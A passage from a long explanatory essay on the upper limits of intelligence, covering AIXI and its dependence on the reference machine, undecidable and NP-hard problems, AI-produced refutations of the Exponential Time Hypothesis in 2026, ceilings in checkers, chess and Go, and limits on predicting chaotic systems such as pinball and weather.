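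They also see a connection with large language models. A model trained to predict a very broad range of data could in principle approach Solomonoff's predictor, and added planning software would supply the other part of AIXI. This gives some reason to think that present methods could lead to superintelligence, but they call the arguments incomplete and inconclusive.

Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* proves that no short, elegant program can do nearly as well as Solomonoff's predictor. For any computable predictor, Legg constructs a sequence in which every bit is the opposite of what the predictor predicts. The program that generates the sequence runs the predictor and flips each prediction, so it is only slightly longer than the predictor itself. A predictor that can learn every sequence up to a complexity of *n* bits must therefore have a complexity of about *n*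 bits or more, even with unlimited time and data. The same holds for agents that learn from rewards, because they have to predict those rewards.

Legg adds a result in the style of Gödel. Beyond a complexity that he puts at around 1,000 bits, predictors this powerful exist, but a given formal system cannot prove that any particular program is one of them. He argues that progress at that level has to come mainly from experiment.

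These results may matter less in practice than they seem to, because the sequences that only complex predictors can learn take an enormous amount of computation to generate. Legg shows that one small predictor eventually learns every sequence that some program can generate in fewer than 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps for the *n*th bit. That would cover almost anything a real process could produce, although the small predictor would itself be far too slow to use.

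### The choice of reference machine

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the machine that runs the programs. A universal machine can imitate any other using a translation program, so switching machines changes *K* by at most the length of that program. This does little harm to prediction. According to Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the bound on the number of mistakes also changes only by a constant. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) adds that the choice of machine matters only for short sequences, and that a predictor given existing scientific knowledge starts with a long one.

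The choice of reference machine can be disastrous for an agent that acts. For any simple rule of behaviour, such as doing nothing, Leike and Hutter construct a reference machine that gives a high weight to a world that is normal while the agent follows the rule but gives no reward ever again once the agent breaks it. AIXI then follows the rule unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. It never discovers that breaking the rule would not end its rewards, because that world looks exactly like the ordinary one until the rule is broken.

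An AIXI built on such a machine can score close to the minimum when an ordinary machine sets the weights. Any computable policy, including doing nothing, scores close to the maximum for some choice of machine. In one example, AIXI predicts only a third of the bits in a sequence correctly, whereas random guessing would get half right. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is "a relative theory" that depends on the choice of machine.

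Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine, so the problem can't yet be solved by allowing only natural ones. Requiring short translators between machines would not exclude the troublesome ones. Suppose the threat controls AIXI whenever it expects to earn more than a thousandth of the maximum reward by obeying. The translator then needs only ten bits in one direction. Its length in the other direction depends mainly on the rule AIXI is made to follow, which may be very simple. Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents, but they did not prove it.

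Another remedy is to make the agent explore more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends this to reduce the effect of a bad starting point, but exploration has its own dangers. Leike and Hutter describe an agent that eventually overcomes any choice of machine, meaning that its average shortfall from the best possible reward shrinks to zero. To do so, it has to take actions that, by its own estimate, will very probably be harmful or dangerous.

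### Where people stand

Even if everyone agreed on a machine, working out how far the best possible agent could outscore people would require a human score, which nobody has measured. Legg and Hutter expect people to do well in very simple environments but cannot tell how they would do in complex ones, because much of the brain is specialised for the human senses. They suggest that some machine-learning programs might not be far behind people.

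In principle, a tester could generate random programs, test an agent in each one as an environment, and average its results. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and found that it was not straightforward to build. Any such test covers a finite sample of environments, and its result still depends on the reference machine.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Hutter discusses whether intelligence has a maximum. It clearly would have one in a world that consisted only of noughts and crosses, because nobody can improve on a strategy that never loses. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but searching every line of play to the end is infeasible, so players can approach the maximum without reaching it. Hutter adds that minds at the maximum could differ only in their speed and the information they have.

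The Legg-Hutter score has a maximum, which seems to rule out an intelligence explosion, but Hutter doesn't consider this conclusive. In a society of agents close to AIXI, a tiny difference in score might decide which of them survives or gains power. He also accepts that in a world far richer than chess, the proper scale of intelligence might have no upper limit.

Hutter sees no good argument that people are near the top even of what biology could produce. He doubts that they already achieve their goals almost as well as possible, but writes that he "cannot rule it out".

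### No free lunch

Some critics believe that general intelligence is impossible because of the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Roughly, these theorems show that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem with equal weight. A similar result holds for prediction. If all 16 possible sequences of four bits are equally likely, any rule for predicting the fourth bit from the first three is right for exactly eight of them. "Repeat the third bit" does no better than "reverse the third bit", because the first three bits give no information about the fourth.

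Legg and Hutter reply that the theorems assume equal weights, whereas their score gives more weight to simpler environments. Not everyone accepts this weighting. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports a definition based on decision-making in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

General intelligence needs a world in which some patterns persist, so that what an agent has learned remains useful, but it doesn't need that exact weighting. In the real world, unsupported objects keep falling and winter keeps following autumn. People benefit from learning, which they couldn't do if all possible futures were equally likely.

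A weaker form of the objection still holds. For any policy, Leike and Hutter construct an environment that gives the maximum reward for following it and no reward once the agent departs from it. So no agent, including AIXI, can match or beat every other agent in every environment. A general agent can have the best average performance, but there will always be some environment in which a less intelligent agent does better.

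### Bounding superintelligence from above

Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, use AIXI to reason about ASI. They start from the theoretical limit rather than extrapolate from today's systems, because ASI may turn out to be very different from them. AIXI has the highest possible Legg-Hutter score, so any ASI must score below it. A fair comparison between AIXI and a trained model has to give both the same training data, because AIXI starts with no experience and the model has already been trained on a great deal of data.

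This argument does constrain ASI, because no system can learn more from its data than AIXI does when averaged over all computable worlds, using the chosen machine's weights.

But a limit on average performance across worlds does not cap performance in any particular world. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that a specialised algorithm may beat AIXI on a given set of benchmarks, and that AIXI is sure to win only as the set expands towards all computable tasks. An ASI designed for this world could therefore outperform AIXI at medicine or engineering without contradicting any theorem.

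The weights make this gap enormous. If the shortest program for our world has 1,000 bits, its weight is 2<sup>−1,000</sup>, or about 10<sup>−301</sup>. Curing every disease in our world, rather than doing nothing, would raise an agent's score by at most that amount. A reference machine with a shorter program for our world would give it more weight, but nobody knows enough about the world to choose one.

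AIXI is also separate from the environments it reasons about. It considers only computable environments, and because AIXI itself is not computable, none of them can contain an exact copy of it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends the theory to agents that are part of their environment and may meet others like themselves.

The bound also assumes unlimited computation, but any real ASI would have to work within the physical limits. To combine the bound with those limits, a forecaster would need to know the highest score that a given number of operations can achieve. The theory establishes that ordinary programs can approach AIXI's score, but it doesn't usefully estimate how close they could get with 10<sup>40</sup> operations a second, the speed of Lloyd's ordinary-matter computer.

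## Problems that stay hard for any reasoner

AIXI's score is a limit on average performance across all computable worlds. There are also limits on single problems in computer science, and two kinds of problem often come up in arguments about superintelligence. An undecidable problem is one that no program can solve in every case. A program can solve an NP-hard problem, but every known method takes impractically long on the hardest large cases.

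### A problem no program can solve

The standard example is the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will finish or run forever. Suppose someone had written a checker that always gave the right answer. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, then stops if the checker predicts it will run forever and runs forever if the checker predicts it will finish. The checker is wrong about this program either way, so no such checker can exist.

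It is still easy to tell whether many individual programs will halt. The Busy Beaver numbers give some idea of where the difficulty begins. They concern Turing machines, very simple idealised computers. BB(*n*) is the largest number of steps that a machine with *n* internal states can take before it stops. Anyone who knows BB(*n*) can settle the halting problem for every *n*-state machine, because one that is still running after BB(*n*) steps will run forever.

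A group of volunteers proved in 2024 that BB(5) is 47,176,870, but the standard axioms of set theory cannot determine much larger cases. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) recounts on his blog that he and Adam Yedidia showed this for BB(8000) a decade ago, and that a run of AI-assisted improvements brought it down to BB(230) in October 2026. A superintelligence that reasoned only from those axioms could not work out BB(230). It could adopt stronger axioms, but it couldn't prove from the old ones that the new ones are consistent.

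### The travelling salesman

In the travelling salesman problem, a salesman has to visit every city on a list once and return home by the shortest route. With 20 cities there are about 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> possible routes. The problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem whose answers are quick to check, including thousands of problems in scheduling and design. "Fast" means polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP.

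The AI researcher Toby Walsh uses these results in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) as one of several arguments against runaway machine intelligence. No increase in speed would solve the halting problem, and even exponential growth in computing power achieves little against a problem whose difficulty grows exponentially. If each additional city doubles the time needed, a computer 1,000 times faster can handle only ten more cities. At the growth rate Genewein and colleagues estimate, effective compute would increase ten-billion-fold in a decade, which would add 33 cities.

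The arithmetic is right, but it caps intelligence only if intelligence depends on solving the worst cases exactly. People can't solve those cases exactly either. A limit that applies equally to a mouse, a person and a superintelligence doesn't show how far apart they are in intelligence, so it gives no reason to expect a ceiling just above the human level.

In *Complexity no Bar to AI* (2014), the writer Gwern Branwen objects that the argument leaves out the many ways around a hard problem. A system can accept an approximate answer, use more computers or run a more efficient program. A small advantage can also be worth a great deal, as when two companies bid for a contract and the slightly better bid wins all of it.

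The history of the travelling salesman problem supports him. In 1954 George Dantzig, Ray Fulkerson and Selmer Johnson found the shortest route through 49 American cities by hand. In 2006 David Applegate, William Cook and colleagues proved they had found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip. The number of possible routes has more than 386,000 digits, but their program didn't have to try them all. It found a very good route, then proved that whole groups of alternatives must be longer. The proof took about 136 years of processor time, spread over many machines.

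For larger problems, finding a nearly perfect route is much easier than proving that a route is the best. Cook's World TSP has 1,904,711 towns and other places. Keld Helsgaun found a route of about 7.5 million kilometres, which is less than 0.05 per cent longer than a separately calculated lower bound on the length of any route. Even the best possible reasoner could save at most about one kilometre in 2,000, so existing programs are already close to the limit on this task.

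The worst cases of the traveling salesman problem can still be hard for a solver that succeeds on ordinary maps. In *Hard to Solve Instances of the Euclidean Traveling Salesman Problem*, Hougardy and Zhong (2018) arranged 200 points so that Concorde, the leading exact solver, needed several days, more than a million times as long as it took for a standard test problem of similar size.

People also create hard cases on purpose. Cryptographers design ciphers so that nearly every message is hard to read without the key, and a superintelligence might be unable to break a good one. This limit matters in practice, but it also rests on conjecture. Aaronson notes that the hundreds of mathematical results OpenAI released in October 2026 included none on cryptography, and reports that AI companies have begun to investigate whether their latest models can break important systems.

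A good approximation is not always available either. OpenAI's release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns large systems of simple equations. According to the conjecture, it is NP-hard to find a solution that satisfies 1 per cent of the equations, even if some solution satisfies 99 per cent. This implies that, for many other problems, it is NP-hard to improve even slightly on the approximations that fast algorithms already guarantee. The proof comes with a computer-checked version, and specialists were still working through it in late October. If the proof is right, superintelligence will not bring better guarantees for these problems unless P = NP, though it could still do better on the cases that come up in practice.

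### Networks that exist but cannot be computed

Two other papers make stronger claims because they apply to learning itself. Theory guarantees that many tasks have a neural network that is both accurate and stable, meaning that small changes to its input change its output only slightly. Yet the networks developers train are often unstable. The first paper, *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks* (2022), by Matthew Colbrook, Vegard Antun and Anders Hansen, proves that in some cases such a network exists but no algorithm can find it.

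Their examples come from problems such as reconstructing an image from a limited number of measurements, as a medical scanner does. For any whole number *K* greater than 2, they construct a class of problems with three properties:

- No training algorithm, even one that makes random choices, can compute a network correct to *K* digits with a probability above one half.
- Some algorithm can reach *K* − 1 digits, but the amount of training data it needs has no upper limit.
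- Some algorithm can reach *K* − 2 digits with a fixed amount of data.

With *K* = 3, for example, one correct digit is possible with limited data, two may require an arbitrarily large amount of data, and three are impossible.

The theorem assumes that an algorithm can read its input to any finite precision but never exactly. This is realistic, since no computer can store every digit of the square root of 2. Suppose a program has to find two nonnegative numbers *x* and *y* with the smallest possible sum that satisfy *ax* + *y* = 1. If *a* is slightly more than 1, the answer is *x* = 1/*a* and *y* = 0. If *a* is slightly less than 1, the answer is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1. A program that reads *a* as 1.000000 has to stop reading at some point and choose an answer, which the remaining digits could make badly wrong.

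Colbrook and colleagues present their work as a contribution to Smale's question about the limits of intelligence. Their model allows for approximate inputs and rounding errors, as Smale wanted. Unlike most results about NP-hardness, their result doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture, and faster hardware would not remove the limit it establishes.

But the theorem is also about worst cases. It shows that no algorithm succeeds on every problem in the class, but not how often a real scanner would produce a problem on which an algorithm fails. The paper also gives conditions under which an algorithm can compute stable networks, and builds some. The result gives no figure for intelligence, because nobody knows which abilities, if any, depend on the missing digit.

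### Whether learning from people is intractable

Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues make a broader claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They imagine an engineer who can draw as many examples as she likes of situations and how people behave in them. She wants a learning method that will produce a program within a given size limit whose behavior matches a person's noticeably more often than chance.

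Van Rooij and colleagues prove that a method that could always create human-like intelligence by learning from data in a reasonable time could also solve every problem in NP (the problems whose answers are quick to check) with the help of random choices. Most computer scientists believe that is impossible. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that creating human-like intelligence this way is intractable, and that the systems developers produce in the near future can at best be imitations.

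In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy argues in reply that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about the examples. It treats them as if they could follow almost any pattern that a program of the given size could produce, whereas human behaviour follows particular patterns. Some artificial patterns are certainly hard to learn. For example, a short program can generate the output of a good cipher, yet that output looks random to anyone without the key. But human speech and actions aren't designed to hide their patterns.

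Guerzhoy sees two obstacles to repairing the proof. Its defenders would need to define "human-like" precisely enough to show that those particular patterns are hard to learn. They would also have to account for a learning system's inductive biases, the kinds of pattern it tends to find first. A system with suitable biases can learn quickly from data on which a method meant to learn everything would fail.

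This objection shows that the theorem doesn't limit real AI systems, though it doesn't prove that learning human-like intelligence is easy. Even if the theorem were repaired, we would learn little from it about the upper limit of intelligence, because it concerns how hard it is to find a human-like program when one exists.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

If P ≠ NP, no algorithm solves NP-hard problems in polynomial time, but one might still be far faster than exhaustive search. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). It concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with *n* variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". The task is to decide whether some choice of values meets every condition.

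Trying every combination of values for the *n* variables in a 3-SAT problem takes about 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps. The best algorithms had cut this to about 2<sup>0.39*n*</sup>. According to the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), there is a fixed *c* above zero such that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps in the worst case. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) explains that to refute ETH, it is enough to show that for every *c* above zero, however small, some algorithm needs only about 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps.

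OpenAI and Anthropic both announced AI-produced refutations on 26 October 2026. Genewein and colleagues call them "candidate refutations". According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, OpenAI said that its model had found the proof on 16 October and checked it the next day with Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs step by step. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the same running time for both companies' algorithms:

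2<sup>*O*(*n* log log *n* / √(log *n*))</sup>

The *O* hides a constant factor. The exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of *n*, as a refutation requires, but extremely slowly. If the constant were 1 and the logarithms were base 2, the exponent would fall to half of *n* only at about 10<sup>77</sup> variables.

The evidence that ETH is false is strong, but independent review was unfinished in early November. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow wrote that he had not verified the proof himself but thought it safe to assume ETH was "toast". He noted that the Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound and that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had already posted simpler proofs.

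Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams, a prominent sceptic of ETH, are helping to organise the review, but Enter.co reports that they warned against treating their participation as certification. A news article of 7 November, *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026), still described the verdict as pending. In specialists' papers from that month, Brunner and colleagues treat ETH as false, whereas *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes preprints that "claim to refute" it.

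### What a refutation would change

Hundreds of papers use ETH to show that other problems are hard, and those results would lose their support. One such result concerns Cluster Editing, the problem of dividing a network into separate, fully connected groups by adding or removing at most *k* links. ETH implied that the time needed to solve it must grow exponentially with *k*. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) shows how to turn a faster algorithm for 3-SAT into one for Cluster Editing, which removes that limit.

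Other problems don't benefit automatically. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* lists several for which no such improvement is known, mostly because every part of a solution must connect to the rest. The obvious way to express that requirement in 3-SAT adds so many variables that they cancel the gain.

Refuting ETH would not show that P = NP, since the new algorithms are still far slower than polynomial time. The travelling salesman problem would remain NP-hard and the halting problem undecidable. The theorem of van Rooij and colleagues would also still hold, because it assumes a weaker conjecture than ETH.

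Most of the lost limits would return in a slightly weaker form if the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990, is true. It rules out a running time of 2<sup>*n*<sup>*c*</sup></sup> for 3-SAT for any fixed *c* below 1, such as 0.99. The new algorithms don't contradict it. Brunner and colleagues proved that it can replace ETH in many earlier arguments with only a small loss in the limits. For a travelling salesman on a flat map, ETH implied that the exponent of the running time must grow at least as fast as *n*<sup>0.5</sup>, where *n* is the number of cities. The Satisfiability Hypothesis still rules out *n*<sup>0.49</sup>.

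The new algorithms would not help solve any real problem. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) estimates how many variables a problem must have before Anthropic's algorithm beats the best earlier ones. For 3-SAT in general, that number has about 660 billion digits. Majdoddin, who worked with Anthropic's Claude models, reduced that to about 2.6 billion digits. He also argues that no algorithm of the same basic design could gain anything below about 2<sup>6,000</sup> variables. Lloyd's one-kilogram computer could store only about 2<sup>104</sup> bits, too few to hold a problem of that size.

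Impagliazzo told the news agency AFP that he expected no immediate consequences for almost everyone (*Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard, 2026). Williams thought the result might make much more efficient computing possible in many fields. If Majdoddin is right about the design, that would take new ideas as well as better engineering.

The episode shows why anyone estimating the limits of intelligence should not treat a conjecture as a proven upper bound. Other conjectures besides ETH have fallen recently. Aaronson reports that in October 2026 Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, using a crucial idea from an Anthropic model, refuted two that had stood for about half a century. One held that finding the shortest path between every pair of *n* places takes essentially *n*<sup>3</sup> steps. The new method takes about *n*<sup>2.9995</sup>, which for a million places would save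 less than 1 per cent of the steps, even ignoring any extra overhead.

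## Ceilings set by games and by chaotic systems

The limits from physics and computer science apply to every task, but they rarely show how well anyone could do at a particular one. For some tasks, researchers have worked out or estimated a ceiling directly. A board game has fixed rules and clear outcomes, so a best possible result exists even if nobody has found it. A chaotic system limits how far ahead anyone can predict it, and the limit depends on how fast prediction errors grow.

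### Checkers

In *Checkers Is Solved* (2007), Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that checkers ends in a draw if neither player makes a mistake. The game has about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> possible positions. They worked backwards from finished games to find the correct result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, about 39 trillion positions. They then searched forwards from the opening until they reached those positions. They could skip most positions because proving that a player can hold a draw takes only one good reply to each of the opponent's moves. The work still took about 10<sup>14</sup> calculations over 18 years.

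The best possible result against a perfect opponent is therefore a draw, which makes the ceiling exact. Marion Tinsley, the long-time world champion, came close to it. He lost fewer than ten games in about 40 years, and in 1992 he beat Schaeffer's program Chinook by four wins to two, with 33 draws.

But the proof doesn't show how high a player could score against ordinary opponents. Many strategies are perfect in Schaeffer's sense that they never lose, yet one that sets traps will beat a careless opponent more often than one that plays for the safest draw.

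### The rating of perfect chess

Chess has more than 10<sup>40</sup> possible positions, too many for the same method, so people have tried to estimate its ceiling from ratings. The US Chess Federation adopted Arpad Elo's rating system in 1960 and the international federation followed in 1970, according to *Should These Quantities Be Linear?* (2023). If a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½, a player rated *d* points above an opponent should average this score per game:

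1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>)

A 200-point lead gives an expected score of 0.76, and a 400-point lead gives 0.91. The formula uses only the difference between ratings, so two ratings are comparable only if the players belong to the same pool, where they play each other or share opponents.

*Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) rated players by their moves instead of their results. Regan and Haworth compared the moves in large sets of tournament games with the evaluations of chess programs much stronger than any human, then related the quality of the moves to the players' Elo ratings. They found little or no rating inflation, which means that a given rating had stood for about the same quality of play over the years. Regan also extended the line relating errors to ratings to a player who makes no errors, and estimated that player's rating at roughly 3,600. The best humans are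 rated about 2,850, so they would score little more than 1 per cent against that player.

Chess programs have since reached that number. Leading versions of the program Stockfish have ratings above 3,600 on CCRL, a widely used list, and newer versions still beat older ones. This doesn't refute the estimate, because the programs on the list play each other rather than rated humans, and nobody has a reliable way to compare ratings between the two groups. But the extrapolation partly measures the program used to judge the moves, because a player who always chose that program's move would seem to make no errors, even where the program was wrong.

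Other methods give much higher figures. Jeremy Rutman extrapolated the trend in drawn games, reasoning that perfect players would always draw. Diogo Ferreira (2013) had the program Houdini play 24,000 games against itself at different search depths, and each extra half-move of depth added about 66 rating points. Extrapolating that gain to the depth of a whole game would give another estimate.

A third calculation gives an upper bound. Suppose a player rated 2,900 picks at random from three reasonable moves each turn, one of which is always perfect. Over a 38-move game, the player has about a 1 in 10<sup>18</sup> chance of playing perfectly and getting at least a draw, assuming that perfect chess is a draw. The Elo formula converts that expected score into a gap of about 7,400 points between this player and a perfect one.

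| Method | Main assumption | Rating of perfect play |
|---|---|---|
| Human errors reduced to zero | The judging program is always right | About 3,600 |
| Draws rise to 100 per cent | The trend stays straight | About 5,200 |
| Search reaches the end of a 38-move game | Every half-move keeps adding 66 points | About 6,600 |
| Search reaches the end of a 64-move game | The same | About 10,100 |
| Lucky player, 38 moves | One of three reasonable moves is perfect | At most 10,300 |
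| Lucky player, 64 moves | The same | At most 15,200 |

Games between people last about 38 moves on average, and games between computers about 64. Using one length instead of the other is enough to change the last two estimates by thousands of points.

Draws make the rating of perfect chess depend on the opponents and the openings, so no single number is correct. Moving first is enough of an advantage that a very strong program can probably always draw as White. *Elo rating*, an encyclopedia article, concludes that such a program would score at least 25 per cent against perfect play, even if it lost every game as Black. That score corresponds to a gap of 191 points, so perfect play could be rated no more than 191 points above today's best programs, however much better it was. To detect larger differences in skill, testers have to start games from positions that are nearly lost for one side.

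### How far professionals were from perfect Go

Go players have a more natural unit, the handicap stone. A weaker player can place extra stones on the board before the game begins, and the number needed to make the game even measures the gap between the two players. Professionals traditionally guessed that the best of them would need about three or four stones against a perfect opponent, whom they called the god of Go. The Japanese champion Fujisawa Hideyuki was more modest, and thought that if the god of Go knew 100 things, he himself knew about six.

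Go programs have since covered much of the traditionally estimated gap between top professionals and perfect play. In January 2018 Tencent's program Fine Art gave Ke Jie, then one of the world's best players, a two-stone handicap and won. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaGo Master could give three stones to the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, but warned that the figure applied only between versions of its own program. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, beat Master by 89 games to 11.

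These results suggest that the estimate of three stones was too low, but they don't show how strong perfect play would be. The best programs still make huge mistakes in unusual positions. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to find weaknesses in KataGo, a program far stronger than any human, and the opponent won more than 97 per cent of its games. The amateur Kellin Pelrine learned its strategy and won 14 games out of 15 against a program similar to KataGo. A perfect player would not lose such games, so the best programs may still be far below the ceiling.

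### Why better measurement buys little time

In games, all the information is on the board. Prediction usually starts from imperfect measurements, and in a chaotic system a small initial error grows exponentially. If the error starts at ε, it reaches ε*e*<sup>λ*t*</sup> after time *t*, where λ is the growth rate. The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size Δ, which happens at

*T* = ln(Δ/ε) / λ

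Making the measurement a thousand times more precise divides ε by 1,000 and lengthens the forecast by ln(1,000)/λ. If the error doubles every two days, λ is ln 2 / 2, or about 0.35 per day, and the gain is 6.9/0.35, or about 20 days. A second thousandfold improvement would add another 20 days. Each extra day requires multiplying the precision by the same factor.

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for the AI research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that some abilities have ceilings. They define a superintelligence generously, as something with unlimited thinking power that still has to obey physics. People might have little room to improve at a task for two reasons. The task may be so easy that they already do it almost perfectly, like noughts and crosses, or so hard that even a superintelligence couldn't do it well. Predicting a chaotic system is hard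 in the second way, because no amount of thought can supply the digits missing from a measurement.

Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence could still predict a good deal about chaotic systems. Nobody can know the temperature in Paris on a given day next year, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Averages are often predictable even when individual events aren't, but in some systems the averages also shift chaotically. Heninger and Johnson suspect that parts of human behaviour are unpredictable for similar reasons, which would make people harder to manipulate.

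### Pinball

Heninger analysed a simplified pinball table, where a ball bounces without friction between three round bumpers. The bumpers have a radius of 2 centimetres and stand 5 centimetres apart. Two balls that start on slightly different paths hit the curved surface at slightly different angles and separate further on the way to the next bumper. The gap between them grows by a factor of at least 2 × 5/2, or 5, with each bounce.

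Suppose a machine could place the ball to within the width of an atom, about 10<sup>−10</sup> metres. After 12 bounces the uncertainty would be 5<sup>12</sup> times larger, or 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a bumper, so the machine could no longer predict whether the ball would hit or miss. Quantum mechanics prevents it from doing much better, because fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its speed less certain. A player who could place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre would lose track by the fourth bounce, so a millionfold gain in precision adds only about eight bounces.

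The calculation is sound, but critics denied that it limits skill at pinball. Good players catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns the ball, and keep it away from the bumpers. Heninger had described this strategy himself. The critics pointed out that the best players can play until they are too tired to continue, so their scores would be the same if the limit were 120 bounces instead of 12.

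A player who can nudge the ball needs even less foresight. Suppose the uncertainty grows fivefold at each bounce, and the player can tolerate an error of 1 centimetre. The player can then keep the ball on course indefinitely by correcting its path to within 2 millimetres before every bounce, whereas 12 bounces without correction would require atomic precision. Faster corrections can make up for poorer predictions, and slow reactions can be offset by correcting more strongly. Engineers already use fast feedback to hold turbulent plasma inside experimental fusion reactors, although they can't predict the plasma's movements far ahead.

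Control has limits too, because it requires fresh measurements and some way to act. A chaotic system soon departs from the intended path once the controller can no longer measure or act on it. Opponents can also counter the controller's actions or choose their moves at random. Heninger and Johnson's argument therefore works for tasks that consist only of prediction, or where nobody can intervene after the start. For other tasks, a limit on prediction limits performance only if every good plan depends on the unpredictable part.

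### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Weather is the chaotic system that scientists have studied most closely. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that better measurements cannot extend weather forecasts indefinitely, because errors grow faster at smaller scales. An error in the position of a single cloud may double within an hour or so and then spread to larger patterns. If errors instead doubled at a steady rate, good enough measurements could extend forecasts to any length.

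If halving the initial error adds two days to a forecast, halving it again adds one day, the next halving adds half a day, and so on, then all the halvings together can never add more than four days. Lorenz's model behaved similarly. Zhang, Sun and colleagues explain in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019) that this result depends on how the energy of the motion is divided between large and small scales. If the small scales had relatively little energy, forecasts could be extended without limit.

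The evidence for the two-week limit is mixed. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* notes that errors doubled every two to three days in Lorenz's 1969 model, which left out an important process that feeds storms. The meteorologist Joseph Smagorinsky put the limit for large weather systems at three weeks or more, and Lorenz later accepted that some features are predictable more than a month ahead.

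Zhang and colleagues tested the limit with the model that the European weather centre uses for its daily forecasts. They ran sets of ten 20-day forecasts from six starting dates, first with the errors that real measurements have and then with errors a tenth as large. Useful forecasts reach about 10 days, up from 7 days three decades earlier, and the smaller errors extended this by up to 5 days. At 15 days, the forecasts in a set differed almost as much as randomly chosen weather for that time of year. In one case, northern Europe had a severe cold spell, but a forecast that began with almost perfect information showed slightly mild weather there.

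Kerry Emanuel, one of the paper's authors, said in Penn State's *Predictability limit* that the forecast horizon was around two weeks, remarkably close to Lorenz's estimate. Nedjeljka Žagar and Istvan Szunyogh questioned how the experiment dealt with errors in the model. A model can be used to find the atmosphere's limit only if errors grow in it the way they do in the atmosphere.

Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, reduced the initial errors in a physics-based model to as little as a thousandth of their present size. The forecasts stayed useful for steadily longer until the errors reached about a tenth of their present size. Further reductions helped less and less, and the forecasts levelled off at 12 to 13 days. The exact figure depends on how much error a user will accept, but Lorenz had predicted the levelling off.

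### Forecasts of thirty days

In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) used GraphCast, a neural network weather model from Google DeepMind, to challenge the two-week limit. GraphCast learned from several decades of past weather and advances the state of the atmosphere six hours at a time. They asked whether any starting state would lead it to an accurate forecast far beyond two weeks.

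They took two starting times a day throughout 2020, 732 in all, and repeated the following procedure for each:

1. Run a forecast from the best available record of the weather at that time.
2. Compare it with the weather that actually followed.
3. Calculate how small changes in the starting state would reduce the error, make those changes, and run the forecast again.
4. After many rounds, extend the forecast by three days and continue.

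Tuning the starting states on 14 days of weather cut the error at ten days by 86 per cent on average and by at least 77 per cent in every case. Extending the tuning to 32 days for 61 of the starting times produced forecasts that remained useful by the usual standard for 27.5 days and kept some detectable skill for 33 days.

The main objection is that the method tunes a forecast's starting state against the weather that followed, which nobody can do when forecasting next month. Voosen (2025) reports in *30-day forecast?* that the tests used only historical data and that experts urged caution. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge that they cannot find such starting states in real time. They claim only to have shown that the states exist, which they argue would be hard to explain if small errors always ruined a forecast within two weeks.

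But the tuned states may compensate for flaws in GraphCast as well as correct errors in the weather record. The procedure can adjust more than ten million numbers in each starting state, so it has many ways to make one flaw offset another. To check this, Vonich and Hakim gave the same states to Pangu-Weather, a different AI model. The states reduced its four-day forecast error by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast. Some of the difference arose because Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted information, but Vonich and Hakim accept that much of the gain is specific to GraphCast.

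They also give reasons to think the improvement is partly real. The average adjustment strengthened the large-scale circulation of air between the equator and the subtropics, which other evidence suggests the weather record underestimates. The adjustments were about as large as the record's typical errors, and repeating twelve cases with a different record gave similar results.

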